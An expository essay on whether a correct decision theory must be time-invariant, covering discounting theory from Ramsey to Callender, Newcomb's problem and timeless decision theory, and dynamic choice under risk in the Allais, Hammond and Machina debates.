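# Time-Invariant Decision Theories, and Whether the Correct Decision Theory Must Be One

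## What it would mean for a decision theory to be time-invariant

A decision theory is a general account of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Roughly, a decision theory is time-invariant if it treats a choice the same way whenever the agent faces it, so the date alone makes no difference. Economists use a version of this idea to study saving and impatience. Philosophers of rationality and some researchers on artificial agents use other versions, and whether a correct decision theory has to be time-invariant depends partly on the version used.

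Suppose that on 1 June 2027 an agent can have $100 that day or $110 the next day, and takes the $100. A year later the agent gets the same offer, $100 on 1 June 2028 or $110 on 2 June. The agent's beliefs, needs and values have not changed. Could a correct decision theory approve of taking the $100 in 2027 and of waiting for the $110 in 2028?

Real people often have good reasons to answer differently in different years. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points to the need for ready money, since people who cannot fully foresee their future constraints have little reason to make the same choice on both occasions. Another reason is doubt about the future. Podgorski observes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that a voucher for dinner in a year's time is worth less than dinner tonight partly because the restaurant may close or one's tastes may change, and nobody thinks it irrational to allow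 for that. The case rules out these reasons by holding needs and beliefs fixed, but it cannot rule out the agent's knowing in 2028 that the year is 2028. The question is whether that knowledge alone could justify a different choice.

### Three claims under one name

"Time-invariant decision theory" has no settled meaning. Halevy defines time invariance as a property of preferences. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) applies the word to dilemmas. It also treats an algorithm that stays the same under a shift in time as dynamically consistent, whereas economists treat time invariance and dynamic consistency as separate properties. At least three claims need to be distinguished.

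In one sense, a decision theory is time-invariant if its decision rule gives the same verdict at every date when beliefs, values and options are the same. A rule fails this test if through 2029 it selects the option with the highest average payoff, and from 2030 it selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Offered either $100 for certain or a coin flip for $300, someone following this rule flips the coin in December 2029, since the flip is worth $150 on average. In January 2030 they take the certain $100, even though they have learned nothing new and their goals are the same.

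Another claim is about preferences. Call the time at which the agent ranks the options the evaluation date. Time-invariant preferences rank delayed outcomes by their delay from the evaluation date, and do so in the same way at every evaluation date. Halevy calls this "stopwatch time", in which the length of the wait matters and the calendar date doesn't. An agent can have such preferences whether it takes the $100 in both years or waits in both years, because the property sets no limit on impatience.

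An agent can follow a time-invariant rule without having time-invariant preferences, and vice versa. In Podgorski's example, Garfield hates pain on Mondays. It feels no different to him from pain on other days, yet he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. On a Sunday, he would want to put off a pain from tomorrow to the day after. On a Monday he has no such wish, because tomorrow is Tuesday. His ranking changes even though the delays are the same. Garfield may still follow an invariant rule, because every day he does whatever best serves his values, and only those values mention Mondays. An agent who follows the 2030 rule can have time-invariant preferences over certain, delayed sums even though the rule itself is not invariant. The rule for gambles switches in 2030, but the average payoff and the worst outcome coincide when every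 payment is certain, so the agent's ranking of these sums can stay the same.

The remaining claim is that no calendar date has special standing in the theory. Suppose that, under some theory, an agent should always carry out the plan that looked best on 1 January 2000. If that plan was to take the smaller, sooner sum whenever such an offer came up, the agent takes $100 in 2027 and again in 2028, so the verdicts match. But the theory still singles out a date, and a different date might have produced a different plan. Banning special dates is therefore a stronger requirement than matching verdicts. It may also be more useful, because it rules out "average payoff before 2030, worst outcome afterwards", which a critic can always describe as a single rule that holds at all dates.

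### Time consistency and stationarity

Two other properties are so similar to time-invariant preferences that economists have often confused them. Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that this confusion led to errors in work on how groups should weigh the future. We can distinguish the properties using the $100 and the $110. Each row of the table gives two choices, and an agent has the property in that row if it answers both the same way.

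| Property | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant preferences | In June 2027: $100 now or $110 tomorrow | In June 2028: $100 now or $110 tomorrow |
| Stationarity | In June 2027: $100 now or $110 tomorrow | In June 2027: $100 in a year or $110 in a year and a day |
| Time consistency | In June 2027: $100 in a year or $110 in a year and a day | In June 2028: $100 now or $110 tomorrow |

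Time consistency, which many writers call dynamic consistency, means that an agent's ranking of two dated outcomes or plans does not depend on when the agent evaluates them. A time-consistent agent never wants to abandon its plan for a given day merely because that day has come.

The standard example of failure is the hyperbolic discounter, an agent for whom the value of a reward shrinks in proportion to the wait. In the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent values $100 in one week exactly as much as $200 in two weeks. One simple formula that gives this result is the sum divided by the number of weeks. If the $100 is a year away and the $200 comes a week later, the scores are 100/52, or about 1.9, and 200/53, or about 3.8, so the agent plans to wait for the $200. Half a week before the $100 is due, the scores are 100/0.5 = 200 and 200/1.5 = 133, so the agent now prefers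 the $100. The agent's preferences are time-invariant, because it used the same formula throughout and the formula depends only on delays, but it still abandoned its plan.

Preferences are stationary if, judged from a single date, adding the same delay to both outcomes leaves their ranking unchanged. In the wording of *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025), the effect of a delay on the comparison should not depend on the starting point. This condition is stronger than it looks, because someone with stationary preferences who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow must also prefer $100 on any later day to $110 the day after. If value is proportional to the amount of money, these daily discounts compound until a dollar a year away is worth less than a quadrillionth of a dollar today, which hardly anyone who takes the $100 believes.

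Preferences can also violate stationarity without being irrational. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes a person who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and is certain to have a glass in nine days. They prefer wine to no wine today, but for day ten, the day after that glass, they prefer no wine. Adding ten days to both options has reversed the ranking. The person is still time consistent, because when day ten arrives they still don't want the wine. Schwarz concludes that time consistency, unlike stationarity, has some appeal as a standard of rationality. This seems right for goods like wine, whose value depends on what comes just before and after.

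### Temporal neutrality

Philosophers who discuss time and rationality usually have in mind a more demanding idea called temporal neutrality, the view that an agent should give equal weight to all times of a life. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, states the part that concerns the future. He says we should not care less about our further future simply because it is further off, and so should not, for instance, postpone a pain when we know that this will make it much worse. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes Rawls agreeing with Sidgwick that mere "difference of location in time" is no reason for more or less concern. The thesis *No tears for spilt milk* distinguishes two ways of departing from neutrality. Near-bias is wanting good things close and bad things far away, and future-bias is treating the past and future differently, as when people would rather have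 their suffering behind them.

A neutral agent who has no special need for the money, and no doubt that it will arrive, waits for the $110 in every row of the table. If the agent's tastes are also steady, its preferences are time-invariant, stationary and time-consistent as far as timing goes. An agent who cuts the value of every reward by the same percentage for each day of delay also has all three properties, even though it is not neutral.

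Podgorski's distinction between centred and uncentred bias shows how neutrality differs from time invariance. A bias is centred if one can describe it only by reference to the present, as with a preference for sooner over later. Garfield's bias is uncentred, because he minds Monday pains more whether they are past, present or future. Neutrality rules out both kinds of bias, while time invariance rules out Garfield's but allows centred bias. Time consistency is a third condition, and Garfield meets it, because his ranking of a given Monday against a given Tuesday never changes as the days go by. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to condemn biases like his by showing that they lead an agent to undo earlier plans. Podgorski finds that many of the arguments against other time biases do not apply to Garfield's kind, even though something about his attitude seems plainly defective.

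### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

So far the rule has been a vague "do what best serves your values". The usual way to make it precise is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to find such numbers, using an agent who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned utility 0 and Cardiff 1. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The orthodox rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility.

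Decision theories differ over which probabilities to use in evaluating an act, because an act can be evidence for something it does not cause. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, though the first toss has no influence on the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act, and its followers choose the act with the best expected outcome under those probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about, so its followers choose the act whose effects are best in expectation.

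The two theories usually agree. Robert Nozick published the famous exception in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is linear in dollars.

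| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT treats the choice as evidence about the forecast:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So this agent takes one box. A follower of CDT reasons that the million is already there or already absent, and that nothing done now can alter which. Let p be the probability that it is there. This number is the same for both acts:

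- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead of taking one, whatever p is. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

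Neither formula contains a date, so both theories appear to be invariant rules. But CDT's recommendations depend on whether the agent acts before or after the forecast. A causal decision theorist can approve of training oneself beforehand to be a one-boxer, since the training may influence the forecast, and still hold that taking only one box afterwards is a mistake.

### Why "timeless" does not mean time-invariant

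Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative to both CDT and EDT. The slogan in LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* is that agents should decide as if they determine the output of the abstract computation that they implement. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor presumably gets the forecast by working out what that same computation will yield. If the output is "one box", then it is "one box" in the forecast and in the agent's act alike, so the agent who reasons this way takes one box and finds the million. The output of a computation has no date, much as 17 times 3 came to 51 before anyone multiplied them. (Functional decision theory has since replaced this theory, according to the same LessWrong entry.)

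The word "timeless" in the name of these theories is easy to misread. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a worry about imperfect or hostile predictors, and Gordon Worley raised a different one in a comment. Real agents, Worley wrote, have limited computing power and information, and they revise their decisions as they learn and think. Perhaps, then, they cannot decide "in time-invariant ways", and a theory that requires this may be requiring something they cannot do. Chris_Leong replied that this was not what "timeless" meant, and that the theories have the name because they work out what an imaginary agent at the start of time would commit to doing in the present situation. Worley attributed the worry to confusion about the term and dropped it.

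Another reason the worry fails is that an agent who learns something and then chooses differently has not broken an invariant rule. The rule requires the same verdict only for the same beliefs. A timeless theory such as Yudkowsky's also leaves open whether an agent prefers some dates to others.

Chris_Leong also explains "timeless" differently from Yudkowsky. The explanation better fits updateless theories, in which the agent chooses a whole policy from a standpoint before any observation and then follows it. Chris_Leong was using "timeless" for that wider family. In this sense, a timeless theory may even conflict with one of the three claims about time invariance, because it gives the standpoint at the start of time an authority that no later one has.

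## How discounting theory came to assume time invariance, 1928 to 1964

Economists came to the question of evaluation dates by studying saving. Saving means giving up something now for something later, so a theory of saving has to compare goods at different dates. The usual tool is a discount function, which gives the value of a future outcome as a fraction of the value it would have now. Discounting is exponential if this fraction falls by the same percentage with each additional day of delay. Economists first used exponential discounting as a convenient simplification, but within a few decades many regarded it as the only rational way to discount. One premise of the argument that persuaded them is a form of time invariance.

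### Ramsey and Samuelson

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it wrong to discount the future at all, calling it "ethically indefensible" (quoted in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*). Where he did allow for discounting, he argued for a constant rate because, according to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, plans would otherwise change as the future came nearer.

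Suppose a planner in 1928 discounts steeply over the first twenty years and gently after that, and so weighs 1960 against 1970 at the gentle rate. A successor who restarts the same schedule in 1955 weighs those two years at the steep rate, and may abandon the plan. A successor who kept 1928 as the starting point would still apply the gentle rate and keep the plan. So the argument for a constant rate already relied on time invariance.

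Paul Samuelson's 1937 note on the measurement of utility supplied the model that economists still use. In it, an agent multiplies the utility of each period by a discount factor, once for every period of delay, and adds up the results. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) gives the example of Homer, who will give up a donut today only for two donuts tomorrow. Homer's discount factor is one half, so a donut in two days must be worth a quarter of a donut now, and one in three days an eighth. The model also applies the same factor to everything Homer cares about, including donuts and dental care.

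Samuelson did not argue that people ought to choose this way. According to Callender, Samuelson called several of the assumptions arbitrary, doubted that economists could learn much from such a person, and denied that the model had any bearing on welfare.

### Strotz's derivation

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will keep to it if their circumstances turn out as they expected. He saw that the answer depends on whether they discount a day by its calendar date or by how far off it is. Suppose he is looking forward to champagne on 26 September, his birthday. The weight he gives that day will stay the same as it approaches if it depends on the date, but will probably rise if it depends on how far off the day is.

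His main result, about discounting by distance, has a short proof if time is measured in whole days. Let D(d) be the weight of an outcome d days away, with D(0) = 1.

1. On day s, the agent multiplies the utility of an outcome on day t by D(t − s). This is where time invariance enters as a premise, because the weight depends only on the delay, whatever the two dates are.
2. To choose between an outcome on day t and another on day t + 1, the agent needs only the ratio of their weights. From day 0 this ratio is D(t + 1)/D(t), and from day s it is D(t + 1 − s)/D(t − s).
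3. Now add the premise that the agent must never reverse a plan. The two ratios then have to be equal. If the ratio were 0.9 from day 0 and 0.5 from day s, an agent offered 70 units of utility on day t or 100 on the next day would at first choose the 100, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. On day s it would switch to the 70, since 0.5 × 100 = 50.
4. The equality has to hold for every evaluation date up to day t, including day t itself. Setting s = t turns the second ratio into D(1)/D(0), which is just D(1). Call this number k.
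5. Each further day of delay therefore multiplies the weight by k, so D(1) = k, D(2) = k², and in general D(t) = kᵗ. This is exponential discounting, or no discounting at all if k = 1.

Strotz modeled, in continuous time, a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period. The best plan makes the discounted value of a little extra consumption the same at every date. If the consumer recalculates later, the old plan is still best only if the weight on future consumption falls by the same percentage per unit of time, however far ahead the consumption is. Strotz called this the harmony case, and thought that most people are not born discounting this way.

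### A reversal in numbers

The discount function that Strotz thought typical overvalues whatever is close at hand, as the hyperbolic discounter in the previous section does. A version of that agent's formula that also works when the delay is zero is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Offered $100 now or $150 tomorrow, the agent compares 100/1 = 100 with 150/2 = 75 and takes the $100. If both sums are delayed by another ten days, it compares 100/11, or about 9.1, with 150/12 = 12.5 and plans to wait for the $150. It keeps to this plan until day nine, when the two scores tie at 50, and on day ten it takes the $100.

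An exponential discounter who halves the value of everything for each day of delay makes the same first choice, 100 against 75. Ten days ahead, the discounted values are about 0.098 and 0.073. Both have shrunk by a factor of 1,024, so their ratio is still four to three, and the discounter prefers the $100 both then and on the day.

Strotz saw many signs of the hyperbolic pattern. People resolve to save or to stop smoking, starting next month. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of army life, but not immediately. People who foresee their own reversals can commit themselves in advance, for example by joining a savings club that pays low interest, or they can choose only among plans that they will actually carry out. Later writers developed this second idea into the contrast between naive and sophisticated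 planners.

### Counting from a fixed date

Now drop the premise that weights depend on delay, and let them depend on the calendar date of the outcome. The hyperbolic formula can stay as it was, except that the agent counts days from 1 June 2027, whatever today's date is:

value = amount / (1 + days from 1 June 2027 to the payment).

The table compares this agent with the one who counts from the present.

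| Evaluation date and offer | Counting from the present | Counting from 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: $100 today or $150 tomorrow | 100 against 75: takes the $100 | 100 against 75: takes the $100 |
| 1 June: $100 on 11 June or $150 on 12 June | 9.1 against 12.5: plans to wait | 9.1 against 12.5: plans to wait |
| 11 June: $100 today or $150 tomorrow | 100 against 75: takes the $100 | 9.1 against 12.5: waits |

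The agent that counts from 1 June keeps to its plan, and would do so with any other discount function instead of the hyperbolic one. It gives each date a fixed weight, so the passing of time cannot change how it compares two dates.

This agent's preferences are steady, but they give 1 June a special role that seems to have no point, much as Garfield minds pain more on Mondays. On 1 June the agent gives up $50 rather than wait until the next day. Ten days later, with the same needs and beliefs, it waits a day for the same $50. By June 2028 it discounts a payment by less than 0.3% for a day's delay. It has become very patient without learning anything, and an agent that counted from 1 July would be most impatient in July.

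Some starting points make more sense, such as birth, because people have reasons to discount differently as they age. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, describes a person who, when deciding at age t, gives a reward at age s the weight t/s. At 20, this person gives a weight of 1/2 to a reward at 40 and 1/3 to one at 60. At 30, the weights are 3/4 and 1/2. At both ages, the earlier reward gets one and a half times the weight of the later one, so the person's plans stay the same even though the discount rate falls throughout life.

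Drouhin also proves that agents who add up utility over time have stable plans exactly when the weight they give an outcome is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the date of the decision and one that depends only on the date of the outcome. The decision-date factor scales every option equally, so it cannot affect the choice. Exponential discounting is one of many ways of discounting that meet this condition.

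This does not refute Strotz, who said that his argument needed discounts to depend on distance in time. His premise is also weaker than full time invariance, because he required only the discounting to be the same from every evaluation date and let the utility of consumption vary with the date, as with the birthday champagne. Drouhin points out that if utility grows with the date by exactly the percentage that discounting removes, the two cancel, and utility can then be varied further to produce any pattern of calendar weights. He therefore calls the exponential form in Strotz's result a mathematical artefact, and complains that later economists remembered the exponential but forgot that utility could change with the date.

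### Koopmans's axiom

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans started from conditions on how an agent ranks infinite streams of consumption. He proved that an agent who meets these conditions must be impatient, at least for broad classes of streams.

One of his conditions is stationarity. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, illustrate it with an agent who eats one fruit in each period. Take two streams x and y, push each back by one period, and put the same fruit f into the gap at the front of both. The ranking must not change:

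(x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (y₁, y₂, …) if and only if (f, x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (f, y₁, y₂, …),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Schwarz notes that the version for single outcomes, in which one simply adds a delay, comes from Fishburn and Rubinstein's work in 1982.

The axiom rules out some choices that look coherent. Suppose an agent prefers an apple followed by x to a banana followed by y, and a banana followed by x to an apple followed by y. If the agent is stationary, it must then prefer x to y. Otherwise banana-then-y would be at least as good as banana-then-x, and apple-then-y at least as good as apple-then-x. Together with the agent's two preferences, this would rank apple-then-x above itself. Now suppose the same agent prefers cherries followed by y to dragonfruit followed by x, and dragonfruit followed by y to cherries followed by x. By the same reasoning, it must prefer y to x. No stationary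 ranking fits all four choices, although the choices themselves don't contradict one another.

It is hard to see why rationality should forbid this. The occasional wine drinker in the previous section also breaks Koopmans's axiom but seems reasonable.

Stationarity alone does not lead to exponential discounting either. Drouhin explains that one must also assume that the utility of a stream is the sum of separate contributions from each period. Without that assumption, the result is a recursive formula, which Beals and Koopmans (1967) later use in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*. The value of a stream then depends on this period's consumption and the value of the rest of the stream, and the same function gives the value of both the whole stream and the rest. The discount rate need not be constant. Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson (1964) continued this work in *Stationary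 utility and time perspective*, and HET Website credits them with a persuasive case that time preference should depend on the level of consumption.

Koopmans also warned that the axiom applies only to the agent's present ranking of streams, and leaves open how the agent will rank the remaining streams a period later. This is easy to forget because the recursive formula includes a value for the stream that begins next period. That value is the one the agent puts on the stream today, but readers naturally take it for the one the agent will put on it next period. The later ranking is sure to match today's only if the agent keeps using the same function, which is again time invariance.

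People make the same mistake when they interpret experiments. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, discusses the common finding that people choose $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week for $120 if both payments were pushed back a year. They give both answers on the same day, so they haven't changed their minds. To find a reversal, the experimenter would have to ask them again a year later.

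### Whether only exponential discounting is rational

Callender traces the normative standing of exponential discounting to Strotz's theorem, combined with the idea that an agent whose plans reverse can lose money for nothing. Suppose the agent who counts from the present owns a claim to $100 on 11 June. On 1 June a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to $150 on 12 June, for a fee of $1. The agent accepts, since by its formula the exchange is worth about $3.40. On 11 June the trader offers $100 immediately for the $150 due the next day, for a fee of $10. The agent accepts again, because it values $150 tomorrow at $75, which is less than the $90 it would get today after the fee. It ends up with the $100 it would have had anyway, minus $11 in fees.

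Neither an exponential discounter nor the agent who counts from 1 June would pay to undo an exchange merely because the date has come, so the latter would turn down the second trade. The threat of exploitation therefore supports time consistency, but it cannot by itself show that discounting must be exponential.

To close this gap, Callender adds a second premise, that it is arbitrary to care about a calendar date as such. This makes preferences time-invariant, and Halevy showed that preferences that are both time-invariant and time-consistent are stationary. The usual assumptions about utility then yield the exponential form. Callender's later paper derives both premises from temporal neutrality. If nearness to the present should not matter, preferences should not change as the present moves, and if calendar position should not matter, they should not change with the date. However, a fully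 neutral agent would not discount at all. Callender grants that his derivation uses a weaker kind of neutrality, which allows a discount rate of zero but does not require it.

Callender thinks this is the best argument available for exponential discounting, but he rejects it. One objection is that the agent loses money only to a trader who knows when the agent will switch and at what price, and few people ever meet such a trader. Another is that people change. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems more strange than rational. Neither objection is very strong. The agent's plans conflict even if nobody profits from the conflict, and the second objection does not apply when the agent's values stay the same.

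A better objection is that discounting that looks hyperbolic is often sensible. Callender argues that it may be the best policy for people whose futures are full of hazards, and cites work by Sozou (1998) on risks of unknown size. Suppose an agent does not mind waiting but does not know how reliable the payer is. If its uncertainty about the payer's default rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one default a day, the chance that the payer is still solvent after d days is exactly 1/(1 + d). On 1 June this agent values every promise as the hyperbolic discounter does, and it takes $100 now over $150 tomorrow. If the payer is still solvent on 11 June, the agent has evidence that the payer is reliable. It now puts the chance of one more solvent day at 11/12, so the promise of $150 tomorrow is worth $137.50, and the agent waits as planned. An experimenter who asked about its preferences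 only on 1 June would have recorded hyperbolic discounting.

Defenders of the standard can answer that this agent is discounting for risk, while their rule concerns only time. Callender doubts that anyone can separate the two. As time passes, people age, change their tastes and die, and a person who did none of these would be so unlike us that their discounting could hardly be a model for ours. He adds that nobody looks for a pure discount rate for distance in space, since how far people want to live from a rubbish dump depends on smells and roads. This is a fair complaint against researchers who call their subjects irrational. It is a weaker objection to the principle itself, which one can still test on cases where beliefs and needs stay fixed, like the repeated offer of $100 or $110.

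Callender likes Katie Steele's 2021 reply, which puts preferences about calendar dates in the utility of an outcome and only preferences about nearness to the present in the discount function. Strotz divided them the same way in 1955, and Drouhin's point about Strotz applies here too. If utility can depend on dates in any way, the agent who counts from 1 June qualifies as an exponential discounter, and exponential discounting requires nothing more than time consistency.

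## Whether to decide afresh at each choice point, 1970s to 1990

The agents in the previous section knew what they would get and when. An agent facing risk can change its mind for a reason unrelated to delay. After it makes a plan, chance rules out some of the outcomes it considered. The agent may then rank its remaining options as if it were starting from there, or it may keep its original ranking, in which the ruled-out outcomes still count.

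Economists draw such problems as decision trees. A tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where the branch is random with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach, as Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

### The Allais choices as a tree

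In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles that cause trouble for expected utility. Lotito gives this version:

- First pair: $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second pair: an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people take the certain million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No expected utility maximizer can do both. The options in the first pair share an 89% chance of $1 million, and those in the second share an 89% chance of nothing. Removing these shared chances leaves the same comparison in both pairs, 0.11 × u($1 million) against 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), where u is utility.

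In 1968 Howard Raiffa turned the problem into a decision in two stages. In the tree for the second pair, the agent first faces a draw with an 89% chance of nothing and an 11% chance of reaching a choice node. At the node it can take $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million overall (11% × 10/11), and planning to take the million gives an 11% chance of $1 million. These are the two options in Allais's second pair, so most people would plan to gamble. But at the node they would be choosing between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a one in eleven risk of nothing, and many would take the million.

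A simple rule produces this pattern. Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 100 and 200, and a cautious agent scores each gamble halfway between its average utility and its worst possible utility. This agent makes both of the usual Allais choices. In the first pair, it scores the certain million at 100 and the alternative at 54.5. In the tree, it scores its options as follows.

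| When the agent evaluates | Take the million | Gamble on $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | average 11, worst 0: 5.5 | average 20, worst 0: 10 |
| At the choice node | average 100, worst 100: 100 | average 181.8, worst 0: 90.9 |

The agent plans to gamble if it wins the draw, but when it wins, it takes the million instead. Its formula and values have not changed. It has learned that it won, but its plan was made for that case.

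Gambling at the node would keep the plan in the original tree but create the same problem in another. Suppose the 89% branch pays $1 million instead of nothing. The two plans are now Allais's first pair, and most people would plan to take the million. The options at the node are the same as before, so a person who would gamble there would break that plan.

Expected utility maximizers avoid the problem in both trees. They value a plan at 0.11 times the value of what they choose at the node, plus a fixed amount from the other branch, so the better choice at the node also makes the better plan.

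A trader can make the cautious agent pay for its change of mind. Suppose the agent owns a ticket with an 11% chance of winning $1 million. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the prize with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, for a fee that costs the agent one unit of utility. The agent accepts, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 5.5. If the ticket wins, the trader offers the certain million back for another fee of the same size. The agent accepts again, since 98 is more than 89.9. It now has the prize it started with, minus two fees. If the ticket loses, it is out one fee. Either way it does worse than if it had refused both trades, and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. (Some deny that losses spread over time show any irrationality.)

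### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Peter Hammond began in 1976 with a case that involves no risk. A person deciding whether to try an addictive drug would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm. The second-best outcome is never to start, and the worst is to become an addict. But anyone who starts will become addicted, and an addict prefers to carry on. Lotito describes how this moved the discussion beyond Strotz's consumers, since it matters only that the person's preferences reverse, whatever the cause.

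By 1988 Hammond had extended the argument to risk, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The core of it is short, and Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set it out with two small trees:

1. Offer an agent a choice between two gambles, p and q, and suppose it chooses p.
2. Now put the same choice behind a draw. With probability α the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it gets a third gamble, r.
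3. Assume that the agent treats the choice as a fresh start, and so does whatever it would do if the choice stood alone. It then chooses p again.
4. Assume also that its choices in the tree match its ranking of whole plans. It must then rank "p with probability α, otherwise r" at least as high as "q with probability α, otherwise r".
5. This holds for every p, q, r and α, and is known as the independence axiom. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, it maximizes expected utility.

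In the Allais trees, p is $1 million for certain, q is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, α is 11%, and r is either nothing or $1 million.

Gul and Lantto use "consequentialism" for the fresh-start assumption in step 3, but Hammond called a very similar condition "consistency" and used "consequentialism" for the demand that two trees with the same achievable outcomes should lead to the same results, however they are drawn. A summary of the 1988 paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and praised by Hammond, also lists an easily missed premise. The agent's rule has to cover every possible finite tree, so that the proof can use whichever trees it needs.

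Step 4 also assumes reduction, which means that the agent treats a two-stage gamble like a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent 2002) states the result that, for an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who accepts both reduction and fresh starts, time consistency holds if and only if independence does. An agent who wants to make the Allais choices must therefore give up reduction, fresh starts or time consistency.

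In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond argues that a rational agent should start afresh at each node because it in effect faces a new tree there, and should avoid outcomes in it that it could have known it would regret. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the Allais choices himself and later decided that they were a mistake. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems little compared with the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

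The man is clearly mistaken, because the price of the car doesn't affect what the radio is worth to him. It is much less clear that a person who has escaped an 89% chance of ending up with nothing should ignore that chance when choosing. A defender of the Allais choices can therefore accept everything Savage says about the radio and still reject step 3.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the assumption that an agent should ignore branches that chance has ruled out. The independence axiom requires an agent to rank what happens on one branch without regard to the others, and people who reject expected utility reject exactly this. Asking them to forget the other branches once chance has ruled them out reimposes that requirement in another form. Machina, as quoted by Gul and Lantto, says that a risk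 the agent has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" even if it never came about, and that this does not make it irrelevant.

At the choice node in the Allais tree, Machina's version of the cautious agent therefore still counts the 89% chance of nothing, even though the draw has ruled that outcome out. It does not treat the choice as one between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The two options score 5.5 and 10, as they did before the draw, so the agent gambles as planned. The trader can sell it the first exchange but not the second.

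Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The coin favours her daughter. If the mother decided afresh at this point, she would toss again, because she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to either child outright, and she would never stop tossing. A sensible mother gives the treat to her daughter, because her son has already had his chance.

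The example shows that deciding afresh can be foolish, but it depends largely on fairness. Gul and Lantto suspect that such cases matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk. (Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* has since reopened the debate for preferences about fairness.) A person who has survived the draw in the Allais tree owes nothing to anyone on the lost branch. Machina has to say that surviving a risk changes what it is reasonable to want for oneself. That may be right if the experience leaves the agent relieved or disappointed, but an agent deciding afresh would also take that feeling into account, because it is part of their present situation.

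Gul and Lantto use this thought to find a condition weaker than Hammond's. Suppose an agent reaches a node where one of the gambles it ranked best at the start is still available, and every option there was also available at the start. The agent has no cause for disappointment or elation, since it has lost nothing it wanted and gained nothing new, so choosing that gamble should still be acceptable. They prove that for agents who keep to their plans, prefer better prizes and have continuous preferences, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two.

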